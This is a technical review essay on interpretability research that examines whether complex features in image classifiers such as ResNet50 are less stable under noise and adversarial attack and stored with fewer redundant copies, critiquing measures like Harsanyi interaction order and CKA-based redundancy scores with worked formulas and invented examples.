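
One remedy is to divide the typical change from the clean value by the standard deviation of the feature's value across clean images. A change of 0.5 is large for a feature that normally varies by 0.2 between images, but small for one that varies by 5. This measure would show whether noise changes a feature more than switching to a different image does. It would also remove the effect of a feature's scale, which might explain part of the reported trend.

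The correlation between clean and noisy values across images would show whether a feature still distinguishes the images that contain it from those that don't. It does not reflect changes that affect all images alike. If noise halved the value of the "drooping ear" feature in every photograph, the correlation would be 1, but the ear's contribution to the invented beagle score would fall from 5.1 to about 2.6. If a feature drops to zero in every image, the correlation is undefined because the noisy values do not vary, and researchers would have to count the feature as a failure.

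If an explanation lists features, it also matters which ones stay on the list when the image changes. Two papers measure this in concept bottleneck models, which predict a set of human-named concepts and then classify the image from those concepts alone. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) uses the concept flip rate, the average number of concepts whose predicted state changes under a perturbation, and separately tracks how often the predicted category changes. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the Jaccard similarity, the number of concepts active in both the clean and the corrupted image divided by the number active in either.

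For the baseline, an existing model, this similarity dropped as low as 0.3 on noisy images. At 0.3, if the clean and noisy lists each contained ten concepts, they would share only four or five. The paper's own model scored 0.3 higher on average across types of corruption, so the instability is not inevitable. Both papers apply these measures to the whole list, but counting how often each feature switches on or off would give a score for each feature that researchers could compare with $K$.

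Any of these measures would be more informative plotted across noise levels than reported as a single number. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) derives how stability depends on a noise parameter for a single attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different parts of the input. Stability changes linearly with this parameter for one simple choice of weights. With random weights, it also depends on whether the layer still attends to the same parts of the input after noise is added.

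### Tests since 2025

No study since 2025 appears to have tested whether an individual vision feature's stability under noise or attack depends on its complexity. The closest evidence concerns the depth of the feature's layer.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, measured the channels of a ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50. They compared each channel's output $z$ for a clean image with its output $\hat{z}$ for a corrupted version $h(x)$, and divided the change by the change in the image:

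$$D = \frac{\lVert z - \hat{z} \rVert}{\lVert x - h(x) \rVert}.$$

A channel's output counts as robust if $D$ stays below a chosen threshold. Because $D$ uses the clean output, it reflects systematic shifts that a variance would miss. Under both Gaussian noise and fog, the proportion of robust outputs fell from the network's first stage to its fifth, and again from the fifth to the ninth. The drop was sharpest at strict thresholds. Other corruptions gave the same pattern.

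This finding points in the same direction as the ResNet50 result, and it comes from a related network and a better measure. But deep layers also contain simple features, because residual connections pass them forward. The proportion might fall because the complex features in deep layers are less stable, or because all the features there are. Yang and colleagues did not score complexity, so we can't tell which from their data.

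They did show that stable channels matter for the network's decisions. In the first stage of the network, they kept either the more robust or the less robust half of the channels, set the others to zero and trained a new linear classifier on clean images. Accuracy fell less under corruption when they kept the more robust half. A training method that favours robust channels also lowered a ResNet-50's error score on a standard corruption benchmark from 76.7 to 72.4, while its accuracy on clean images fell from 75.7% to 74.5%.

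Other kinds of network do not show the same trend with depth, so depth alone is a poor guide to how stable a feature will be. *Robust Onion* (2026) describes early-layer features in transformer-based object detectors as more vulnerable to noise, based on how much features from clean and degraded images overlap. The denoising network's channels were most stable in its middle block. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that in two language models, targeted attacks became less effective in deeper layers while untargeted attacks became more effective.

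Several recent studies use sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a large dictionary of features and rebuild each activation from a few of them. Gao and colleagues compared all of a transformer's dictionary features at once, using the angle between the features of a clean image and those of its corrupted copy. The extra training had improved accuracy on blurred images but barely changed the distribution of these angles, so the features as a group were no more stable than before. A single angle per comparison cannot show whether some features had become more stable and others less so. Some papers on these dictionaries use "feature stability" differently. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) use it to mean the chance that a similar feature reappears when the autoencoder is retrained.

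Stevinson and colleagues made a similar comparison using a dictionary of 49,152 features for a CLIP vision transformer, a model trained to match images with captions. For 10,000 images, they recorded which features were active at several layers in the clean, attacked and noisy versions. They present this as a preliminary feasibility test, and they too compare sets of active features rather than tracking each feature individually.

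A few papers do examine features one at a time, though for other purposes. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) ranks features by how differently they respond to clean and attacked images, then uses the top-ranked ones to detect attacks. In *Line of Sight* (2025), attacks usually altered hundreds of features, and the ones that changed most seemed random and not directly connected to the attack's goal.

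*Beyond Semantics* (2026) scores how much each dictionary feature in three CLIP models depends on context, using a very small shift of the image rather than noise. Most features scored low, but the high scores formed separate peaks, so the sensitive features fell into distinct groups. Scoring the same features for complexity would show whether the features in those groups are also the complex ones.

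## Features that combine many parts of the image

A second line of evidence that complex features are fragile uses a different definition of complexity. Quanshi Zhang, a computer scientist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and his collaborators measure complexity by interaction order, the number of image parts that must all be visible for an effect on the class score to occur. If a patch of fur raises the score for "beagle" by itself, that effect has order 1. If the score rises further only when an eye, a nose and a mouth are all visible, that additional effect has order 3.

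Unlike the score K, interaction order depends only on how the output changes when researchers hide parts of the input, not on the network's layers.

### Calculating an interaction

The calculation comes from game theory, where John Harsanyi used it in the 1960s to measure what a group of players gains by cooperating, beyond what smaller groups within it could already gain. Here the players are parts of an image, usually square patches, and the gain is the network's output. Researchers mask a patch by replacing it with a neutral value, such as the average colour. If $x_T$ is the image with only the patches in the set $T$ visible, and $v(x_T)$ is the network's output for it, the Harsanyi interaction of a set of patches $S$ is

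$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(x_T).$$

The sum runs over every subset $T$ of $S$, including the empty set and $S$ itself. A term is added when $T$ leaves out an even number of the patches in $S$ and subtracted when it leaves out an odd number. The order of the interaction is $|S|$, the number of patches in $S$.

Take two patches of a beagle photograph, one showing an ear and the other a muzzle, with these invented scores.

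| Visible patches | Score $v$ | Interaction $I$ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ear only | 2.0 | 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0 |
| Muzzle only | 1.5 | 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5 |
| Both | 4.0 | 4.0 − 2.0 − 1.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 |

Alone, the ear adds 1.0 to the score and the muzzle adds 0.5, so without an interaction the two together would raise it from 1.0 to 2.5. With both visible, the score is 4.0. The remaining 1.5 is the order-2 interaction, which disappears if either patch is masked.

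The four interactions add up to the full score of 4.0, but this would be true for any function and any number of patches, so it is not evidence that networks work by combining patches. It is more informative that only a few interactions are large. In *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that 80% to 95% of interactions had almost no effect in the networks they examined. They call the large ones "concepts", but these are combinations of input parts, not directions in an activation space, and they do not claim that these match human concepts.

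The number of masked images doubles with every extra patch, so researchers use few patches. With 12 patches, they need 4,096 masked versions of each image.

### Why noise should affect high-order interactions more

In *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2023) studied networks whose weights are random. They found that adding noise to the input and early layers of an ordinary network closely imitates random weights, then derived a formula for how much an interaction varies under noise.

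They approximate an interaction as a product with one factor for each part of the input:

$$I(S) \approx U \prod_{i \in S} \left(1 + \frac{\varepsilon_i}{\tau}\right).$$

$U$ is the interaction's strength without noise, $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise added to part $i$, and $\tau$ is the distance between a part's real value and its masked value. Without noise, every factor is 1. If noise pushes one part to its masked value, that part's factor is 0 and the effect vanishes, as it would if the part were masked.

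When the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, each factor has a mean of 1 and a variance of $(\sigma/\tau)^2$, so the average of its square is $1 + (\sigma/\tau)^2$. The factors are independent, which means that the average square of the product is the product of the average squares. Subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(I(S)\big) = U^2\left(\left(1 + (\sigma/\tau)^2\right)^{|S|} - 1\right).$$

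The table shows the result for $U = 1$ at two noise levels. The middle column is the straight-line approximation $|S|(\sigma/\tau)^2$ for the lower level.

| Order | Variance, $\sigma/\tau = 0.1$ | Straight line, $\sigma/\tau = 0.1$ | Variance, $\sigma/\tau = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| 5 | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.539 |
| 10 | 0.105 | 0.100 | 1.367 |
| 50 | 0.645 | 0.500 | 73.4 |

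Ren and colleagues describe the growth as exponential. The formula has that form, but growth is close to linear while $|S|(\sigma/\tau)^2$ is small. At the lower noise level, an order-1 effect typically varies by 10% of its strength and an order-10 effect by 32%, which is a real but moderate difference.

### What the formula leaves out

The product is only the lowest-degree term of a Taylor expansion, which expresses the network's output as a sum of powers of its inputs. A full interaction can also contain squares and higher powers of each part. Ren and colleagues also prove that extending such a term to more parts always increases its variance, but the guaranteed increase can be small. For example, if each added part enters as a square and $\sigma/\tau$ is 0.1, ten more parts guarantee a rise of only 22%.

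Taylor expansions are also awkward for describing ReLU networks. These networks are piecewise linear, so within one piece their raw outputs contain no products of inputs. Interactions arise mostly where the pieces join, and a smooth expansion around a single point does not describe those joins. It is still plausible that an effect requiring many parts has more ways to fail, but the exact formula may not hold.

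The table also gives every interaction the same strength. Variance depends on $U^2$, so an order-10 interaction would vary less than an order-1 interaction if it had less than about a third of its strength. Ren and colleagues argue that networks trained with noise learn noise-sensitive interactions more weakly, and in their experiments, networks with random weights had weaker high-order interactions than standard networks.

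An interaction's predicted sensitivity, relative to its strength, also depends partly on the masked value the researchers chose. Ren and colleagues rescaled each input to have a standard deviation of 1 across the dataset, then masked it by moving it 0.5 towards its average. A pixel two standard deviations brighter than average would still be 1.5 brighter after masking, so a masked patch can keep much of its content. Doubling the distance $\tau$ that each input is moved would cut $(\sigma/\tau)^2$ to a quarter.

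Finally, the formula gives each part one value and one draw of noise. This suits tabular data, where each part is a single column, better than images. In the group's CIFAR-10 experiments, each patch was 4 by 4 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 48 numbers, each with its own noise. A network that averages over a patch would cancel much of this noise before combining the patch with others.

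### Experiments with noise and attacks

Ren and colleagues tested the prediction on small networks trained on CIFAR-10, handwritten digits and two tables of data, one from a census and one about television news. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 and recomputed the interactions. The average variance rose with order, and the average effect divided by its variance fell. They divided each CIFAR-10 image into 64 patches, drew 12 at random from the central area and kept the other 52 masked throughout, so even the "complete" image was mostly masked.

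With these settings $\sigma/\tau$ is 0.1, and the formula predicts that the variance rises from 0.010 at order 1 to 0.127 at order 12. That is less than a thirteenfold increase, in nearly equal steps. But Ren and colleagues report that the measured variance grows exponentially. If they are right, the formula with equal strengths cannot explain most of that growth.

One possible reason that noise affects high-order interactions more is the way interactions are calculated. An order-1 interaction combines two network outputs, an order-5 interaction combines 32, and an order-12 interaction combines 4,096. Half the outputs are subtracted, so any change that noise causes equally in all of them cancels out. But suppose each output also fluctuates independently, with a variance of 0.01. These fluctuations do not cancel, and the interaction's variance is 0.02 at order 1, 0.32 at order 5 and about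 41 at order 12. The variance grows exponentially with order even if the network makes no meaningful use of twelve patches together. Measuring the variance at each order in a network with random, untrained weights would help show how much of the growth comes from this arithmetic.

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar noise test on a wider set of networks, including AlexNet, VGG-11 and ResNet-20 (a small relative of ResNet50), and also found that variance rose roughly exponentially with order. They then tested adversarial perturbations. For each image, they selected the interactions that were more than 5% as strong as the strongest one, attacked the image and checked whether each interaction changed sign. A change of sign means that a combination of patches that had counted for the correct class now counted against it, or the reverse. The share of interactions that changed sign rose with order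 in AlexNet and VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, and in networks trained on the two tabular datasets.

A change of sign affects an explanation more seriously than a change of size, because the explanation would list evidence for a class as evidence against it. The test also extends the pattern from random noise to attacks. But high-order interactions are again sums of more outputs, so small disturbances could reverse their signs more easily. If the selected high-order interactions were also weaker on average, a smaller change would be enough to reverse their signs. Comparing interactions of equal strength would separate the effect of order from the effect of weakness.

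### New images and wrong labels

Zhou and colleagues also asked whether interactions found in training images recur in test images of the same class. For each order, they compared the average effects in the two sets using a weighted form of the Jaccard similarity, in which 1 means identical effects. The similarity was higher for low-order interactions. Ren and colleagues give figures for the tables of data:

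| Order | Census | Television news |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 9 | 0.38 | 0.15 |

To study overfitting, Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet, VGG-11 and ResNet-20 on data with up to 30% wrong labels. A network can fit a wrong label only by memorising something peculiar to that image. Networks trained with more wrong labels had stronger high-order interactions and learned their low-order interactions later.

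A smaller experiment suggests a reason. Zhou and colleagues trained a five-layer network on inputs of ten zeros and ones, where the correct output was 1 only if every number in a chosen subset was 1. When the subset was small, the network learned the rule directly. When it was large, the network first learned a mixture of lower-order interactions and later removed them. If training ended before the network removed these interactions, it could be left with a poor substitute for the rule.

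These results show that low-order interactions recur more reliably from one image to another, but they don't measure robustness to noise. An interaction could persist under heavy noise in every image that contains it and still be rare in the test set. Almost all the evidence comes from Zhang's group, although Ren and colleagues cite work from outside the group, by Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2022), for the finding that complex interactions generalise less well.

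### Work since 2025

The group's later papers mostly concern generalisation. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) split a set of training images in half and trained one VGG-16 network on each half. They counted an interaction in the first network as generalisable if it was also strong in the second, with the same sign. More than 70% of the order-1 effect was generalisable, but only 32.75% of the order-6 effect was. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025) also reports that generalisation falls as order rises.

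Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* that the interactions that generalise are mostly low-order, while those that do not are concentrated at middle orders, with few at either extreme. They base this on the training of networks including AlexNet and VGG-16, in which the interactions that appeared once overfitting began were mainly of middle order. So although the share of interactions that generalise may fall steadily with order, the unreliable ones are most numerous at middle orders.

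Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, went beyond correlation by adding terms to the training objective that encouraged or suppressed interactions of chosen orders. They then attacked the resulting networks. These are the accuracies under attack for one of the two network designs they tried on each of two tabular datasets.

| Network | Census | Commercial |
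|---|---|---|
| Low-order | 42.4% | 29.8% |
| Normal | 38.2% | 27.0% |
| Middle-order | 15.9% | 23.7% |
| High-order | 7.3% | 22.0% |

This is the group's best evidence that order itself affects robustness, because the researchers set the order deliberately. However, they tested whole networks under attack on tabular data, not single features in noisy photographs. Changing the objective could also have altered the networks in other ways.

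Deng and colleagues also use the word "order" differently. For them, it is the number of other parts visible when they measure how two parts affect each other. A pair's effect with 20 other parts visible adds together Harsanyi interactions of every order from 2 to 22, so a network can be "high-order" in this sense without being dominated by high-order Harsanyi interactions.

Deng and colleagues trained low-order and high-order networks on CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. The low-order networks were more robust but made little use of an object's overall layout, while the high-order ones depended on it heavily. A classifier that must tell similar animals apart by how their parts fit together may therefore have to rely on some fragile interactions.

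### Where order and depth disagree

These findings support the ResNet50 result only if features with a high K also tend to have a high interaction order. There are clear ways a feature could have one without the other.

Order, unlike K, depends on the grid used to divide the image into patches. If an insect's leg fits inside a single patch, the effect of that patch has order 1, the lowest possible, even though ResNet50 needs many layers to recognise the leg and K is near its maximum. Dividing the same patch into four could raise the leg's order to 4 without any change in the network.

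The opposite case is a uniform sky that covers ten patches. It has a low K because blue is easy to read from early layers, but its interaction order depends on how the network combines the patches:

- If the network adds up the blue in each patch, every interaction has order 1.
- If it responds only when all ten patches are blue, there is one interaction, of order 10.
- If it responds fully to any one blue patch, there are interactions of every order from 1 to 10, all equally strong and with alternating signs.

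People find a small ball and a large ball equally easy to recognise. Zhou and colleagues argue that the large ball is a higher-order concept for a network, because the network has to check that many more pixels share one colour.

The third kind of sky detector also shows that a feature with high-order interactions can be robust. With two patches, its interactions are 1, 1 and −1. If $\sigma/\tau$ is 0.1, the order-2 interaction has a variance of 0.0201 under the theorem, about twice that of either patch alone. But the detector's output is the sum of all three interactions, and their fluctuations largely cancel. Under the theorem's product approximation, the output's variance is only 0.0001, a hundredth of what it would be with a single patch. The detector is robust because the second patch serves as a backup for the first. Since a feature's value is also a sum of many interactions, we can't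 work out how much it varies from a theorem about single interactions, even if that theorem is perfect.

Zhang and colleagues now include a separate "OR" interaction for effects that need only one of several parts. One such interaction would describe the sky detector instead of many, although its order would still equal the number of patches. They acknowledge that combinations of AND and OR are not the only possible description of what a network computes.

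The same paper comes close to the comparison needed. Zhang and colleagues extracted interactions from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using one photograph from each of the 1,000 categories, but they analysed the class score and did not compare order with K. They also masked blocks of an early layer's output instead of the pixels, so the order does not reflect any combining of parts before that layer.

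To compare the two measures directly, researchers could replace the class score $v$ with the value of one dictionary feature and average the orders of its interactions, giving stronger interactions more weight:

$$\text{average order} = \frac{\sum_{S \neq \varnothing} |S|\,|I(S)|}{\sum_{S \neq \varnothing} |I(S)|}.$$

They could then correlate this average with K across the 10,000 features. Each run of the network yields the values of all the features at once, so with ten patches per photograph and 1,000 photographs, the test would take about a million runs, less than twice as many as the ResNet50 noise test. Repeating it with larger and smaller patches would show whether any correlation depends on the grid.

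## Whether complex features are stored with fewer copies

The sky detector that responds to any one blue patch is robust because, if one patch is hidden, another can still activate it. A network can also have redundancy internally, when several neurons carry the same feature. The redundancy claim about ResNet50 is that complex features have less of this internal redundancy than simple ones.

### Copies and parts

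A feature is redundant if the network could lose some of the neurons that carry it and still represent the feature's value. A distributed feature, whose direction spreads over many neurons, is not necessarily redundant. Suppose ten neurons take part in a "drooping ear" feature. If each neuron carries the whole value, the network has ten copies and needs only one. The feature would be just as distributed if each neuron carried a different part of the value, but it would have no redundancy because the network would need all ten.

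Masking neurons at random distinguishes these cases. If a mask removes 90% of the neurons, a feature with $r$ copies survives with probability $1 - 0.9^r$. The table shows the survival probability for three kinds of feature.

| Feature | 10% masked | 50% masked | 90% masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Ten copies | almost 100% | 99.9% | 65% |
| Ten parts, all needed | 35% | 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion |

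Distributing a feature across neurons can therefore make it more vulnerable to masking than storing it in a single neuron would. Most real features probably fall between the last two rows. For example, if a feature's value is a sum over ten neurons, losing one of them distorts the value without destroying it.

Layers as a whole can be very redundant. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) randomly picked 20% of the neurons (about 410 of 2,048) in the penultimate layer of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. A linear probe trained on these neurons to classify CIFAR-10 images came within 5% of the accuracy of a probe trained on the whole layer. The paper calls this diffuse redundancy, because any random subset above a certain size does nearly as well as the full layer.

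The number of neurons a probe needs often depends on the task, and CIFAR-10 has only ten categories. A probe can tell ships from frogs without any information about whether the image contains whiskers, so the CIFAR-10 result doesn't show that every feature survives the loss of 80% of the neurons. It's still possible that simple features survive and complex ones don't.

### The masking test on ResNet50

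Fel and colleagues adapted this work to single features. They measured the similarity between a feature's values and the penultimate activations over 2,000 validation images, using centered kernel alignment, or CKA. CKA is high when images that resemble each other by one set of numbers also resemble each other by the other set. They then set 10%, 50% or 90% of the activations to zero and measured the similarity again. If $m$ is a mask, a list of 2,048 zeros and ones, the redundancy score is

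$$\mathrm{Redundancy}(z) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_m\big[\mathrm{CKA}(f_n(X) \odot m,\; z)\big]}{\mathrm{CKA}(f_n(X),\; z)},$$

averaged over the three levels of masking. The symbol $\odot$ means that each neuron's activations are multiplied by its entry in the mask. A score near 1 means that masking hardly changes the similarity. More complex features tended to have lower scores, though neither the appendix nor the figure's caption gives a correlation coefficient.

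Fel and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that a few specific neurons hold the feature. A different appendix of the same paper tests for such concentration directly, using the Hoyer score of each feature's direction $d$:

$$\mathrm{Hoyer}(d) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert d \rVert_1 / \lVert d \rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of neurons, $\lVert d \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights in the direction, and $\lVert d \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. A direction that uses one neuron scores 1, and one that uses all 2,048 equally scores 0. Between these ends, the score does not fall in proportion to the number of neurons used. A direction with equal weights on ten neurons scores 0.95, and one with equal weights on a hundred still scores 0.80.

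Hoyer scores varied widely across ResNet50's features, but Fel and colleagues found no clear relationship between these scores and complexity. If complex features had low redundancy scores because they were stored in fewer neurons, their Hoyer scores should have been higher.

Both results can still be true. The Hoyer score depends only on the weights in a feature's direction, so ten neurons that each carry a copy of the feature score 0.95, and so do ten that each carry a different part of it. Complex features could therefore use as many neurons as simple ones but have more parts and fewer copies. Redundancy can also come from neurons with no weight in the feature's direction. For example, if photographs of grass often contain sheep, neurons that respond to sheep carry some information about grass.

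### What the redundancy score responds to

The masking result is only as good as the score, and there are problems with it. CKA starts from two tables of similarities between images. One table, $K_A$, compares every pair of images by the layer's activations, and the other, $K_B$, compares them by the feature's value. With activations and values centred so that their averages are zero, the standard formula is

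$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_A K_B)}{\lVert K_A \rVert_F \, \lVert K_B \rVert_F}.$$

The numerator multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the products. When one side is a single feature and the similarities are ordinary dot products, the formula simplifies to

$$\mathrm{CKA}(f_n, z) = \frac{\sum_i v_i\, c_i^2}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}^2}},$$

where $v_i$ is the variance of neuron $i$, $c_i$ is its correlation with the feature, and $C_{ij}$ is the covariance between neurons $i$ and $j$.

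CKA weights each neuron's squared correlation with the feature by the neuron's variance. A neuron with a standard deviation of 3 counts nine times as much as an equally well correlated neuron with a standard deviation of 1. Features in high-variance directions therefore get a high CKA, while a feature that the layer represents perfectly in a low-variance neuron gets a low one.

Dividing by the unmasked value is supposed to correct for this, but the ratio has a more serious flaw. The numerator is a sum over neurons. A mask that keeps a share $q$ of the neurons keeps, on average, a share $q$ of that sum, whether the feature occupies one neuron or a thousand. The denominator doesn't involve the feature at all. If no small group of neurons dominates the layer, the average ratio is therefore close to

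$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - \delta + \delta / q}},$$

where $\delta$ is the share of $\sum C_{ij}^2$ that comes from the neurons' own variances (the terms with $i = j$). The feature has dropped out. What remains depends on how strongly the layer's neurons covary with one another, so the ratio is a reasonable measure of the redundancy of the layer and a poor one of the redundancy of a feature.

An invented layer of 2,048 neurons illustrates the problem. The neurons have equal variance and are uncorrelated, except that ten may be copies of one feature. Masks remove 90% of the neurons.

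| Feature | Masks that leave at least one copy | Average CKA ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 10% | 0.32 |
| Ten copies | 65% | 0.32 |

The ten-copy feature is much safer, even though both features have the same average ratio. The one-copy feature has a ratio of 0 in nine masks out of ten and about 3.2 in the tenth, when its neuron survives and most of the competing neurons are gone.

This makes the reported trend hard to explain. Fel and colleagues may have drawn only a few masks for each feature, though the appendix doesn't give the number. Most one-copy features would then score near the bottom of the plot, with a few far above the rest, and the bulk of the points could show a real lack of copies that a full average would hide. Neurons that covary with many others also lower the ratio slightly when they survive, so complex features could score lower if they use such neurons. A different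 way of computing similarity between images could also change the result.

The CKA formula printed in the appendix is itself different from the standard one:

$$\frac{\lVert K_A K_B \rVert_F^2}{\lVert K_A K_A \rVert_F \, \lVert K_B K_B \rVert_F}.$$

This is the standard formula applied to the squares of the two tables, which gives even more weight to directions of high variance. The standard formula has the same form when written with the centred activations, as $\lVert A^\top B \rVert_F^2$ divided by $\lVert A^\top A \rVert_F \lVert B^\top B \rVert_F$, so the printed version is probably a slip. But the difference would matter if the researchers' code followed it. In the invented layer, the printed version gives an average ratio of 0.32 for one copy and about 0.13 for ten, so lower scores for complex features would suggest that they have *more* copies.

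Chance correlations also distort the score because the number of images is limited. With 2,000 images, a neuron unrelated to a feature still has a squared correlation with it of about 1/2,000 by chance. This is negligible for one neuron but adds up over 2,048 of them. In the invented layer, the chance correlations of a one-copy feature add up to about as much as its perfect correlation with its own neuron, so about half the numerator of its unmasked CKA comes from chance. The distortion is greatest for features with a low unmasked CKA, because the score divides by that CKA and chance makes up more of it.

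Chance correlations between neurons also inflate the denominator and make the layer look more redundant than it is. In the invented layer, they raise the average ratio from 0.32 to 0.43. Neurons in a real layer are correlated, which usually makes the bias smaller. Shuffling a feature's values across images and recomputing its CKA would show how much of the original value was due to chance.

A linear probe would avoid the main flaw. For each mask, researchers could train a new probe on the surviving neurons, as Nanda and colleagues did for image categories, and record how much of the feature's variance it explains on new images. In the invented layer, the average $R^2$ would correctly rise with the number of copies, from 0.10 for one copy to 0.65 for ten. The probes would need many more than 2,000 training images, but ImageNet has over a million.

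### Networks trained on features of known difficulty

Because the masking test is weak, evidence from other networks matters more. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) chose a set of features and trained networks to output them. This paper and the ResNet50 study use different data, but Lampinen and Hermann worked on both.

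Their basic network had four hidden layers and took a list of zeros and ones as input. It was trained to output an easy feature, the value of one input, and a hard feature, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The two features were statistically independent and each had its own output, so the task required both equally. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately and the hard one much later, and by the end of training it computed both perfectly on new inputs.

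Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer they could predict from each feature's value. This reverses a linear probe, which predicts the feature from the layer. The easy feature accounted for far more variance than the hard one. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had fully learned it, especially while the network was improving fastest on the hard feature.

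Part of the gap came from learning order. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap shrank, but the easy feature still dominated. The rest seems to arise because a network can represent a hard feature in many ways. For example, it can compute whether a sum is odd through various intermediate combinations of inputs, and the variance in these combinations doesn't count towards the feature itself. The gap vanished when they trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance from every pattern of its four inputs.

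The hard features also had sparser codes. A classifier trained to read each feature from the last hidden layer concentrated its weights on fewer neurons for hard features, even when the network had learned those features first.

This is the closest independent support for the redundancy claim, but neither measurement counts copies. A feature can account for a lot of variance because many neurons carry it or because one neuron's activation varies widely. A classifier may use few neurons because the feature has few copies or because it has few parts. The sparsity result also didn't appear in ResNet50, where Hoyer scores showed no clear relationship with complexity. However, the Hoyer score describes the direction a feature adds to the activations, while the classifier's weights describe how to read the feature from them, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

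The result for variance held across networks of different widths and depths and was larger in deeper ones. It was less consistent with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. At moderate dropout rates, networks trained with some common optimisers slightly favoured the hard feature. Features present in 10% of the examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. In ResNet50, a complex feature found in a few kinds of insect is probably rarer than sky or grass, so rarity could explain some of the apparent effect of complexity.

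The image experiments are a more direct challenge. Lampinen and colleagues trained convolutional networks to report the colour, texture and shape of an object. Colour was the easiest to learn and shape the hardest. After the final pooling step, colour took up the most variance in networks without residual connections, but shape took up the most in ResNets. ResNet50 is the same kind of network, and its penultimate layer is also the output of its final pooling step, so this reversal occurred at the corresponding layer.

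When the images contained three objects and the network had to classify each property into only two groups, the ResNets favoured colour and texture over shape. Follow-up experiments suggested that the extra objects were the main cause of the switch. ImageNet's photographs are usually cluttered too, but they differ from these synthetic images in so many ways that nobody can predict from this result which properties ResNet50 should favour.

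### Several neurons for one colour

*Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues, 2022) proposes the feature replication hypothesis: a network learns many copies of simple features, while complex features may have no duplicates.

The researchers tested this idea on handwritten digits, with every 1 on a reddish background and every 5 on a greenish one. They trained a small convolutional network to tell the two digits apart, then counted a neuron as a colour or shape neuron if its correlation with that property exceeded 90%. Of the 32 neurons in the penultimate layer, 26 were colour neurons and 4 were shape neurons, although shape was the better guide to the label. Blocks of neurons were also highly correlated with one another, as expected if they were copies.

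This count is much closer to the definition of redundancy than CKA or variance is. But it comes from one comparison of two features in a tiny network, and the colour filled the whole background. A ratio of 26 to 4 there doesn't show that sky has more copies than whiskers among ResNet50's 2,048 neurons. The same count would be easy to apply to ResNet50, since it requires only the correlation between each feature and each neuron, though few neurons there may reach a 90% correlation with any feature.

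### Complexity defined by merging

Fel and colleagues also cite the agreement between their complexity score, K, and a measure from *Going Beyond Neural Network Feature Similarity* (Chen, Zhou and Yan, 2023). That measure relies on an algorithm that merges neurons with the same function. It compares the incoming and outgoing weights of every pair of neurons or channels in a layer, merges the most similar pair, and repeats until the remaining ones are too different to merge. The layer's complexity is the number of units that no other unit can replace.

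Chen and colleagues could shrink a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10 to 23% of its parameters while its accuracy fell only from 93.5% to 91.8%. On ImageNet, they could remove only about 10% of a ResNet50's parameters. When they merged units in two trained versions of the ResNet50, the more accurate version lost accuracy faster, which suggests that it had fewer duplicate units.

The agreement between K and Chen and colleagues' measure is weak support for the redundancy claim, because their measure defines complexity as a lack of duplicates, which makes complex representations less redundant by definition. It also gives one count for a whole layer rather than a score for each direction in a dictionary, so a comparison across 10,000 features would need a further step. Fel and colleagues mention a strong correlation between the two measures but don't describe such a step. Their figure plots K against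 the masking score, and they take the trend as confirmation of the link because the masking score and Chen and colleagues' measure both concern redundancy. That also makes the agreement less useful as outside support for K.

A probe on ResNet50 can do without 80% of the penultimate neurons on CIFAR-10, but merging can remove only 10% of the network's parameters on ImageNet. The difference in tasks explains some of this gap, but the network probably also has few exact duplicates. Its neurons seem to overlap, so that many different subsets contain enough information for an easy task. Copies in a network like this are mostly approximate, and a feature can have the equivalent of several copies without any two neurons being interchangeable.

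### Whether more copies would protect a feature from noise

If complex features have fewer copies, that might explain why they vary more under image noise. Averaging several noisy measurements usually gives a steadier result, and a feature with many copies could benefit in the same way.

How much it benefits depends on whether the copies make the same errors. Suppose that noise gives each of $r$ copies a variance of $s^2$, and that the errors of any two copies have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of their average is

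$$\frac{1}{r^2}\Big(r s^2 + r(r-1)\rho s^2\Big) = s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1 - \rho}{r}\right).$$

The table shows the result for $s^2 = 1$.

| Copies | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
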